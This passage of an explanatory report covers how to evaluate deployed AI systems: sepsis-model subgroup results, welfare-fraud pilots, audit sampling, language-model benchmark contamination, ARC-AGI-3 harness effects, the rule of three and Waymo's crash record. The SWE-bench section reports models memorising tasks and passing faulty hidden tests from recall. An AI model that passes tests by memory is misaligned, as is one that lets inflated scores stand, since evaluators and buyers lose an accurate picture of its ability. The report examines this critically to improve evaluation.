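|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 54 | 35.2% | 99.2% | 0.87 |
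| 34 to 69 | 445 | 58.9% | 91.1% | 0.86 |
| Over 69 | 550 | 67.1% | 67.8% | 0.75 |

At the same threshold, the model missed nearly two-thirds of the young patients with sepsis and raised false alarms for nearly a third of the old patients without it. The AUCs for the two younger groups are almost equal, so a table of AUCs alone would not show the missed cases. But only 54 young patients had sepsis, so the margin of error on the model's sensitivity for that group is about 13 percentage points either way.

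A system can also have a higher AUC overall than in the subgroup that matters most. In Dutta and colleagues' test, the AUC was 0.89 for all patients but 0.75 for those the emergency department admitted to hospital. This can happen because the AUC compares every patient with sepsis to every patient without it. The admitted group included 74% of the sepsis cases, while people who went home from the emergency department made up 70% of those without sepsis. About half of all pairs (0.74 × 0.70 = 0.52) therefore compared a septic patient ill enough to be admitted with someone well enough to go home, a distinction doctors need little help to make.

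The AUC also depended on the definition used. The same scores had an AUC of 0.94 under the definition that US hospitals use for quality reporting, 0.89 under the one common in research and 0.85 under the one designed for public health surveillance. Buyers comparing two vendors' figures should therefore check that both are based on the same definition and the same mix of patients.

### Accuracy on the line

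Researchers have often found that the system that does best on familiar data also does best elsewhere, which matters to buyers because most cannot test every system on their own cases. The researchers train many models on the same data, then plot each model's accuracy on familiar cases against its accuracy on shifted ones. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) report in *Accuracy on the Curve* that several teams found the points lie almost on a straight line, a pattern known as accuracy on the line.

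The line appears after a transformation. Write Φ⁻¹ for the function that turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. The pattern is then

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on shifted cases) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar cases) + b

with the same a and b for all the models. If a is positive, a model that is better on familiar cases is usually better on shifted ones too. All the models may still do much worse on the shifted cases. The pattern helps a buyer choose between systems, but it does not show that the best one is good enough.

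Liang and colleagues found that accuracy on a majority group and accuracy on a minority group follow a curved relation when the mix of groups changes between training and testing. They trained 500 models per dataset, typically with 90% of cases from the majority and 10% from the minority, and then tested them on an even mix. The curve was more pronounced when the training data contained a misleading cue. Over some parts of the curve, models that did better on the majority did consistently worse on the minority.

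Overall accuracy can mislead a buyer whose mix of cases differs from the mix in the test. In a made-up example, model A is right on 90% of the majority and 70% of the minority, while model B is right on 96% and 50%. B has the higher overall accuracy when the mix is 90 to 10, at 91.4% against 88%, but an even mix puts A ahead, at 80% against 73%.

### Subsets on which better models do worse

Liang and colleagues knew which cases belonged to the minority. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues looked for such groups without labels to define them. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each dataset, measured each model's accuracy on held-back familiar cases, and recorded which new cases it got right.

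Their program then searched for a set of new cases, of a fixed size, on which the models with high accuracy on familiar cases did worst compared with the others. There are too many possible sets to try them all, so the program gave each case a weight between 0 and 1 and gradually adjusted the weights to make the correlation between accuracy on familiar cases and accuracy on the new set as low as possible. The researchers repeated this for different set sizes and reported the largest set with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

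| Dataset | New cases | Share in the largest such set |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 75% |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 50% |
| Tumour slides from two other hospitals | 146,722 and 129,838 | 40% and 25% |
| Everyday objects from another photo collection | 2,656 | 30% |
| Wildlife at another camera location | 6,122 | 25% |
| Sketches of objects | 3,929 | 6% |

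The correlations were strongly positive on the complete sets of new cases. The correlation for chest X-rays was 0.86, so a buyer who looked only at average accuracy in the new hospital would have seen no problem.

*Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) quotes the senior researcher, Marzyeh Ghassemi, making a stronger claim, that the best model on average could be the worst for 6 to 75% of the new data. The percentages in the table do not measure quite that. With a correlation of −0.3, models with higher familiar accuracy tend to do somewhat worse on the set, but familiar accuracy accounts for only about 9% of the variation between models (0.3² = 0.09), so the best model need not come last.

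Someone who chooses the cases after seeing the results can also easily find some on which the worse model beats the better one. Suppose one model is right on 90% of 1,000 cases and another on 80%, and their errors are independent. The better model will be wrong and the worse one right on about 80 cases. Someone who picks out those 80 can report that the better model scored 0% and the worse one 100%, even if the cases have nothing else in common.

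Salaudeen and colleagues chose the cases using some models and measured the correlation on others, so the set could not simply reflect accidental errors by the models used to select it. The reversal was weaker, but did not disappear, when the two groups of models also had different designs. The correlation stayed positive in random sets of cases. It was near zero in the cases that most models got wrong, which suggests that the method found something other than hard or mislabelled cases.

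These checks are good evidence that the reversals are real, but they do not show how large the affected groups are. A group can show a reversal overall because some of its cases reverse strongly, even if many do not reverse at all, so the 75% for chest X-rays does not mean that better models harm three-quarters of patients. The researchers tested the selection on new models, but not on new patients. They could describe some of what distinguished the chest X-ray set, reporting that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions (diseases of the lining around the lungs) or an enlarged central chest area. For most of the other datasets, they had no records that could explain the selection.

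A hospital can use such a set to form a hypothesis. If the method picks out many patients with pleural disease, the hospital should define that group in advance, collect new cases from it and compare the candidate systems again. A reversal that persists on the new cases is a good reason to choose a different system for those patients.

The biologists O'Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026) argue in *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis* that a test set for an open-ended task can never cover all the variation a system will encounter, and that most current measures of transferability are therefore severely misleading outside narrow settings. One of their examples is a model trained on more than 3 million camera-trap images from 18 US studies. Its accuracy was about 97% on images like those it had trained on, but as low as about 36% on other datasets from the same region.

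O'Shea-Wheller and Murray's article is an opinion piece with examples chosen to support it, and 36% was the worst result in that example, so it does not show how often performance falls so sharply. The sepsis results are less bleak, since Epic's range for its revised model roughly matched what outsiders found. The article's two proposals are still sensible. The first is that researchers publish their test images and state the conditions under which a result should hold. The second is that they link to online tools that let readers run a model on their own labelled data. For a hospital or office, running a model this way would amount to external validation before buying.

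### Running the system silently before using it

In a silent trial, the system scores real cases as they arrive, but the people deciding those cases don't see the scores. This tests the system on the real data feed, including fields that arrive late or empty. Dutta and colleagues ran a silent trial of the revised sepsis model on 198,494 encounters at nine hospitals before those hospitals considered using it.

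Testing a system before staff see its output also keeps it from influencing the outcomes used to judge it. Wong, Currey and colleagues could not rule out such influence, because their four sites were already using the alerts. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the study's definition of sepsis, so the study can count a false alarm as correct. They found that sepsis rates stayed close to past levels after the new model went live, which makes a large effect unlikely.

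Amsterdam's welfare fraud system, Smart Check, shows why a city should test on new cases even after correcting a known problem. The city built it to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw described the project in a joint 2025 investigation. In early tests, the system wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than others. The developers reweighted the training data, which largely closed the gap on past cases.

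The city then piloted the system on new applications in 2023. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and it did no better than the city's caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. The city ended the project. Subgroups in a short pilot are small, so chance may explain part of the reversal, but the correction clearly did not work on new applications as the developers had hoped. If the city had tested the system only on past records, it would have believed that it had solved the problem.

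### Watching the inputs and the outcomes

A successful trial shows only that a system worked during the months it was tested. Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUC for each week of their trial and detected no decline, but the trial lasted less than six months. Once a system is in use, its owner needs to keep checking it.

The quickest checks are on the inputs. Suppose 4% of claims at the invented claims office normally arrive without receipts. In a month with 833 claims, the office would expect about 33 without receipts, and by chance the number would seldom be above 45. If 75 arrive, something has changed, and the office can look for the cause before any claimant appeals. An office that runs many such checks needs strict limits for raising an alarm. A weekly check that goes off by chance 5% of the time will produce two or three false alarms a year, and 20 independent checks like it will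 produce about one a week.

Checks on outcomes take longer. If claimants have 90 days to appeal, the newest decisions will always seem to have few errors because most appeals haven't been filed yet. The office should compare each month's decisions after the same waiting period, for example by counting appeals against March decisions at the end of June and appeals against April decisions at the end of July. It will learn about a sudden problem at least three months late, which is a good reason to have officers re-decide a sample of claims straight away.

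The office never learns of some errors, because many people whose claims it wrongly refuses will not appeal and nobody complains about a wrongly paid claim. The sepsis studies have a similar gap, because the definition that Wong, Currey and colleagues used does not count patients as cases if nobody tested or treated them. An audit has to include unchallenged decisions, and the officers who check them should not see the system's answer first.

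### How many novel claims an audit needs

A random audit will include very few novel claims. Suppose the claims office wants to estimate the system's accuracy on novel claims to within 10 percentage points. Rearranging the usual formula for a 95% margin gives the number of novel claims it must check:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / 0.10²

The system's true accuracy on novel claims is 60%, so n = 3.84 × 0.24 / 0.01, or about 92. Only 2% of claims are novel, so a random sample would need about 92 / 0.02 = 4,600 claims to include that many. The office receives 10,000 claims a year and would have to re-decide almost half of them. A random sample of 300 claims would measure average accuracy to within about two points, but it would include only about six novel claims.

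The office therefore has to look for novel claims on purpose. Officers can select claims with unusual attachments, rare combinations of fields or an address in a district that has just had a fire. Suppose they select 500 claims a year this way, and 150 (30%) are novel. Checking about 307 of the selected claims will then yield the 92 novel claims the office needs.

This method has two drawbacks. First, the selected claims are harder than usual, so the office cannot use the system's accuracy on them as the overall average. It has to calculate accuracy separately for selected and unselected claims and weight each figure by that group's share of all claims. Second, the method misses the other 50 novel claims, which show none of the signs, and the system may do even worse on them. A small random sample of the unselected claims is therefore worth keeping, although it will contain very few of those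 50. Estimating the rate of much rarer failures requires other methods.

### Deciding in advance when to withdraw the system

Before release, an organisation can write down which result would lead it to stop using the system, on which cases, and who has the authority to act. If it waits until bad results arrive to decide what counts as bad, it will be tempted to explain them away. Suppose the claims office's audit finds that the system decided 55 of 92 novel claims correctly. Its accuracy on novel claims is then 60%, with a margin of error from about 50% to 70%. Officers are right on 85% of such claims, far above the top of that range. Under a rule based on this comparison, the office would stop using the system for novel claims. It would not do so under a rule based on average accuracy, because the average would still be above 97%.

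A system should be retested after some changes, even if no errors have appeared. These changes include a new version of the software, a redesigned form, a change in the law and, for a hospital, a new scanner or laboratory system. A system that has been retuned to local data should also be retested, because its earlier results came from a different version.

An organisation also can't withdraw a system unless it has an alternative that still works. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have preferred to test both sepsis models silently side by side, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for clinical care and could not turn them off. A claims office would face the same difficulty if it let its experienced officers go, so it needs to keep enough of them deciding claims to take over if the system fails an audit.

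## Testing language models on problems they have not seen

A developer who trains a sepsis model on one hospital's records can hold some back to test the model on cases it has not seen. The buyer of a language model can't be sure that the test questions are new to it. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the public internet, and seldom disclose which text they used. Any test question that has appeared online may be in the training data, possibly with its answer.

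Researchers call it contamination when a model's training data includes test questions or their solutions. This is a form of leakage, but it is harder to find than a patient who appears in both the training and the test set. Outsiders can't search the training data. Even a developer who searches for a question's exact wording could miss a translation, a paraphrase or a forum post that discusses the solution.

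Suppose the invented claims office tests a language-model agent on 200 appeal decisions from a public register, and the agent agrees with the tribunal in 190 of them. The agent may have applied the rules correctly, or the decisions may have been in its training data. If they were, its 95% agreement rate is a poor predictor of how well it will handle next month's claims.

### Seen problems and faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

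Contamination helped end the use of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, as a leading measure of coding ability. Each task comes from a real issue in one of 12 open-source projects. The model gets a description of the issue and the code from before it was fixed, and has to write a fix that passes hidden tests. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, after experts screened 1,699 tasks for faults. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*.

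One reason was that models had seen some of the tasks. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task, for up to 15 turns each, to find out what they remembered. The three were GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Each could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did this from a task's identification number alone. OpenAI did not report how many tasks each model remembered, so the exercise does not show how much this exposure raised the scores.

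The other reason was faulty tests. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that one of its earlier models had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks. Some tests required details such as a particular function name, and others checked for features that were not in the task description. The 59.4% rate does not apply to all 500 tasks, because OpenAI audited only those that had caused trouble. Still, about 82 tasks were faulty, so a model with no inside knowledge could hardly score above 84% (418 of 500).

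These two problems make each other worse. A faulty test can fail a model that solves the stated problem differently from the original repair, but pass a model that has memorized that repair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the later software version that introduced it. Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points of the score, about the same as the rise in the best published score over the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

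### Altering familiar questions

A simple way to check whether a model relies on memory is to change questions it may have seen. GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 test by researchers at Apple, changed the names and numbers in school mathematics problems, and the models of the time generally did worse than on the originals. That result is now mostly of historical interest. *FrontierMath*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reports that high school mathematics was still a challenge for AI systems in mid-2024, but by the end of 2025 they were solving problems designed for top experts.

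Suhana Bedi and colleagues at Stanford University applied the idea to medicine in a 2025 study in JAMA Network Open. They took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard test of medical knowledge, and replaced each correct answer with "none of the other answers". A clinician then kept the 68 questions for which this was the only correct choice, according to The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*. Bedi suspected that models struggled with some clinical tasks because pattern matching was not enough to solve them, as she explained in PsyPost's *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions*.

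According to PcMed Project's *How Robust are Large Language Models in the Medical Setting?*, the study tested DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. All six are now well behind the best models. Scimex's *AI may be good at parroting medical answers* reports that DeepSeek got six of the 68 altered questions wrong, ChatGPT 18 and Llama 26. The models may have got some of these questions wrong in their original form too, so the change lowered accuracy by at most 9, 26 and 38 percentage points respectively. With only 68 questions, each model's score has a margin of error of around ten points.

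A drop in accuracy like Llama's suggests that a model depends on finding a familiar answer among the options, but the altered questions may also be harder. To choose "none of the other answers", a model has to reject every other option instead of just recognising the best one. Researchers can separate the two explanations by making the same change to questions the model can't have seen. If accuracy falls just as far on those, the new format is the likelier cause.

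A good score on altered questions isn't proof of reasoning either. A model that remembered the original answer and noticed it was missing could pick the right option without any medical reasoning. It is harder for a model to pass from memory when the facts of a case are changed. For example, the claims office could take an old claim that it refused for lack of receipts and add a letter from the fire service confirming the loss. The correct decision would then be to pay, and an agent that still refused would have ignored the letter.

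### Writing new questions and keeping them private

A model cannot have memorised the answer to a question written after its training data ended, provided the developer's stated cut-off date is right and nobody has updated the model since. The question may still resemble ones in the training data. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game that came out after the model's cut-off. The training data could still have included plenty of advice on the first Slay the Spire.

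Keeping test questions private makes them useful for longer, but it is expensive. For its GDPval benchmark, OpenAI has experts in each field write tasks privately and has trained reviewers grade the answers. Outsiders also have more trouble finding mistakes in private questions, whereas anyone could inspect the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified.

Sending a test question to a commercial model makes the question less private, because it passes through the developer's servers. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs reasoning tests for AI systems, therefore uses a semi-private set of questions for commercial models and reserves a fully private set for its competition.

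Hospitals and welfare offices are better placed than most benchmark designers to test a model on cases it has not seen, because their recent case records are new and unpublished. They should check that the contract forbids the provider from training on any records they submit. Otherwise, records from the first test may enter the model's training data and contaminate the second test.

### ARC-AGI-3

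The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test intended to present a new kind of task as well as new problems. It consists of 135 small computer games, 110 of them hidden. A model sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and chooses one action at a time. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal, so it has to discover both by experiment, then plan a way to win and carry it out over several increasingly difficult levels.

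The designers left words, numbers and cultural symbols out of the games and tried to avoid resembling existing video games. They also compared the games with one another, treating two as probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. They made the hidden games different from the 25 public ones, so practice on the public set should help less.

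The score measures how efficiently a model learns, not the share of games it wins. For each level that it completes,

level score = min(1.15, h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is a human baseline from people playing for the first time. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, a model that matched the baseline on the first and then got stuck would score 1/15, or 6.7%.

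When the test came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. A model that played only the first level of every game well would score far higher. The foundation says people can solve 100% of the games, by which it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored about 48% on the public games.

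Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *Results*, the foundation's table of scores, lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.78% and Claude Opus 5 at 30.16%, both in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard test software. The score depends on how many actions a model takes, so 62.7% is not the share of games it won. A model that completed every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline would get the same score, because (1 / 1.26)² is about 0.63.

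### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

Astra also scored 99.9% on the same hidden games. The difference in score comes from the harness, the software that shows the model each screen and passes its chosen action back to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. The standard one gives every developer's model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward written notes. The other uses the provider's own context management, which keeps Astra's hidden reasoning from one action to the next and condenses the history when it gets too long to fit.

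| Reasoning effort setting | Standard harness | Provider's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Contamination can't explain the gap, because the model and the hidden games are the same in both columns. Most of the points Astra lost on the standard harness seem to be due to repeating reasoning it had already done. With its earlier reasoning available, it scored 96.7% even at the lowest effort setting.

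OpenAI had made this argument in July about GPT-5.6 Sol. The official set-up discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize replied that it uses one standard set-up to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Both positions are reasonable, because the standard set-up is better for comparing models and the provider's is closer to what customers use.

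Many reports mistakenly compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the figures come from different harnesses. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage did this. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement for two months.

By late November, ARC Prize's table listed GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The table does not specify the harness, but it lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, so the newer scores probably also rely on the providers' context management and should not be compared with the 62.7% score.

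A buyer of an agent should test the whole product, including the software around the model. If a claims office connects a capable model to software that drops the oldest documents from a long file, the agent may lose a fire-service letter that it needs to decide the claim. The office might then conclude that the model can't handle unusual claims, when the software had removed the evidence.

### Problems that nobody has solved

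Unsolved problems give the strongest protection against memorised answers, because there is no answer to memorise. Epoch AI built a benchmark from problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996), who posed many hundreds of them. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a public catalogue of these problems, picked 68 that he considered both important and difficult, out of 652 that were still open in August 2026 (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*).

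The model must write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. No answer key is needed, although somebody still has to state the problem correctly. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

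Epoch made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the problems, at a total cost of more than $220,000. It solved one of them in all six attempts and two others in only one attempt out of three, so a single run can fail to show what a model can do.

A success on this test is much more informative than a failure. Astra's two proofs show that a model can solve problems that have no published solution, at least in a field where it can check its own work. The 66 failures do not show that it can solve only problems like those in its training data, since human mathematicians had not solved them either. Writing a proof in Lean is also a large task. An earlier AI solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

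Most organisations can't copy this method, because no program can check whether a benefit decision was right. The test also becomes less useful as problems are solved, because models trained later may have seen the solutions. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Epoch's remedy is to drop any problem solved before a model's training cut-off and compare all models on the rest.

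### How a new benchmark becomes familiar

A benchmark can become familiar to a model even if its questions never leak. *ARC-AGI-3* explains how this could happen with the foundation's two earlier tests, in which a model has to infer the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. A developer can ask a model to invent similar puzzles and try to solve them, use a program to check the solutions, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this can produce millions of puzzles. The model has then still never seen the hidden test puzzles, but it has trained on many that closely resemble them.

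The foundation believes this has happened to both tests, whether or not developers intended it. When it gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think a grid of numbers from one of them, the model translated 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning. The test uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt had mentioned neither the colours nor the test's name. This is good evidence that the training data included the public puzzles, but it does not show that the hidden ones had leaked.

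People can also tailor the software around a model to a particular test. The foundation hired researchers to develop general-purpose software using a few public games, then tried it on games the researchers had not seen. Software from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The foundation also released a program that gets 100% on all the public games by replaying human moves, to demonstrate that scores on those games are not meaningful.

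Benchmarks now go from very hard to nearly solved within months. The best score on the second grid test was 3.0% in May 2025, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), and 95.8% in November 2026. After dropping SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Scores on the public part of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark for faults too, as *Separating signal from noise* describes.

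A rapid rise in scores is not enough to tell how much of the gain comes from better models and how much from familiarity with the test. A tester can estimate the effect of familiarity by writing new questions in the same way as the old ones and comparing scores. If the claims office's agent is right on 95% of an old test set and 85% of new claims of the same difficulty, the ten-point gap is a rough measure of how much familiarity has raised the old score.

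### Resemblance to past problems, or a closing gap

Some evidence still suggests that language models succeed mainly on problems that resemble their training data. *ARC-AGI-3* argued in March that reasoning models do well only if their training covers a field and the field offers exact feedback on whether answers are right. Some later results fit that view. ARC Prize lists Inkling 2 Small, a November model from Thinking Machines, at 96.5% and 81.7% on the two older tests but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. However, ARC-AGI-3 is also the hardest of the three tests, and a different harness might have raised the model's score on it.

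The stronger forms of this argument no longer hold for the best models. Before the launch of ARC-AGI-3, the foundation expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even in games they could solve. ARC Prize reports that Astra, with its provider's context management, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The hidden games were designed to differ from the public ones, and nobody had published solutions to the Erdős problems that Astra solved. Recall of past answers can't easily explain both results.

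Developers may have trained their models on large numbers of invented games, and outsiders can't check whether they did. Such training would make the hidden games more familiar to Astra than the games' designers intended. It would not explain the proofs, but those were two successes in 68 attempts. The gap between familiar and novel problems has clearly narrowed for the leading models on tasks with fixed rules, but by how much is uncertain.

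It is also uncertain how far this extends to other kinds of work. ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and it does not claim that Astra has general human-level intelligence. A model playing such a game gets feedback on every action and can try something else, and a model's proof can be checked step by step. By contrast, a claims agent that wrongly refuses a fire victim usually gets only one attempt and no feedback showing the mistake.

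Good results on unfamiliar games therefore give the claims office a reason to try a current model on its novel claims, but they can't replace that trial. The 92 novel claims from the office's audit would make a suitable test set if they are all more recent than the model's cut-off date. The office should run them through the complete product it intends to buy, and write new cases before it tests the next version.

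## Estimating how often rare, costly failures occur

With a trial on 92 novel claims, the invented claims office can distinguish an agent that is right on about 60% of such claims from one that is right on about 85%. The trial is too small to measure how often the agent will do something disastrous, such as paying a large claim into a stranger's account. If that happens once in 10,000 claims, the trial will almost certainly not include an example. The office then needs to know how much it can conclude from a record without disasters.

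### The rule of three

Suppose a system has completed n independent trials without a failure, and let p be the true chance of failure in each trial. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual 95% standard, the highest failure rate still compatible with the record is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

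p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 92 novel claims without a disaster, the upper bound is 3/92, or about 3.3%. The office receives 200 novel claims a year, so it can't rule out six or seven disasters a year. To show that the rate is no higher than one in 10,000, it would need 30,000 novel claims without a disaster, which would take 150 years.

The true failure rate may be far below this bound, or even zero. The 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 after one failure and 6.3 after two.

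### How far a driverless car must drive

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, asked how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. They used a US human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If each mile is a trial, the rule of three gives

n = 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* repeats the report's figure of 275 million miles without a death needed to show, with 95% confidence, that autonomous vehicles have a death rate no higher than that of human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. According to GlobalSpec, no developer had driven more than about 1.3 million miles by then. Even with no deaths, that distance could rule out only death rates above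 about 230 per 100 million miles, roughly 200 times the human rate.

A car with half the human death rate would probably fail this test, because it would average 1.5 fatal crashes in 275 million miles and have only about a 22% chance of having none. After one death, it would need to reach about 435 million miles in total without a second to show the same thing. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before release.

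The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Future roads, weather and traffic are like those in the test.
- The software does not change.
- Failures are independent, so one does not make others more likely.
- Somebody notices and records every failure.

The assumption about software is especially hard to meet because developers update driverless cars often. Strictly, n goes back to zero with each release. Most of a car's behaviour carries over from one version to the next, so the old miles still provide some evidence, but a regulator can't use the formula to work out how much.

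### Waymo's crash record

The robotaxi company Waymo has driven almost as far as RAND's calculation requires. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Crashes with any injury | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
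|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With cyclists | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Across all crash types combined, Waymo had 82% fewer crashes with injuries. The reduction was smallest for front-to-rear crashes, which make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so these include cases where another driver hit its car from behind.

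Waymo reports a 95% reduction in crashes that caused a serious injury or a death. Its figures imply about three such crashes, compared with about 58 at the human rate. Waymo calculates its 95% intervals for crash rates with an exact method for small counts, which gives a range of about 0.6 to 8.8 for three crashes. Even the top of that range is about 85% below 58.

The human comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on ordinary streets in the same counties, including drunk and tired drivers. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It raises the human injury count because about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, but makes no such correction for serious crashes. It can't adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages.

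Waymo did this analysis itself, using methods from Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, made a separate comparison covering about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes, very close to Waymo's own result.

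IIHS found a 68% reduction in all crashes serious enough to report to the police. The reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, and Austin had a 4% increase based on a small sample. The overall figure is based on only 64 Waymo crashes, and the researchers had to judge which incidents an ordinary driver would have reported. The analysis was independent, but its data came largely from the industry, including the mileage, which Waymo publishes voluntarily and its competitors do not publish.

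### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison. By the rule of three, 271.3 million miles with no deaths would give an upper bound of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human rate that RAND used. With one death, the bound would be about 1.7. The RAND rate covers all US roads, including freeways, so it is only a rough standard for cars on city streets.

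The large reduction in serious crashes makes a reduction in deaths likely but does not prove it. A system could prevent most crashes that break bones and still occasionally fail at high speed, killing several people.

Results for single cities need the same caution. Waymo had no crashes with serious injuries or deaths in three of its five areas, and lists a 100% reduction for each.

| Area | Driverless miles | Serious crashes expected at the human rate | Upper bound per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
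|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10.1 | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Waymo's record in Los Angeles is strong evidence that its rate is below the human rate, and its record in Austin is just enough to support the same conclusion. In Atlanta, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of the same clean record.

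### Stopped school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, opened an investigation into Waymo cars that had not stopped (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had a feature that kept cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. After that, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes treat itself as an obstruction and drive on. The first known case was on 22 September. Waymo knew of 12 police citations related to the fault and no collisions. It finished updating all 3,067 affected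 vehicles on 17 November.

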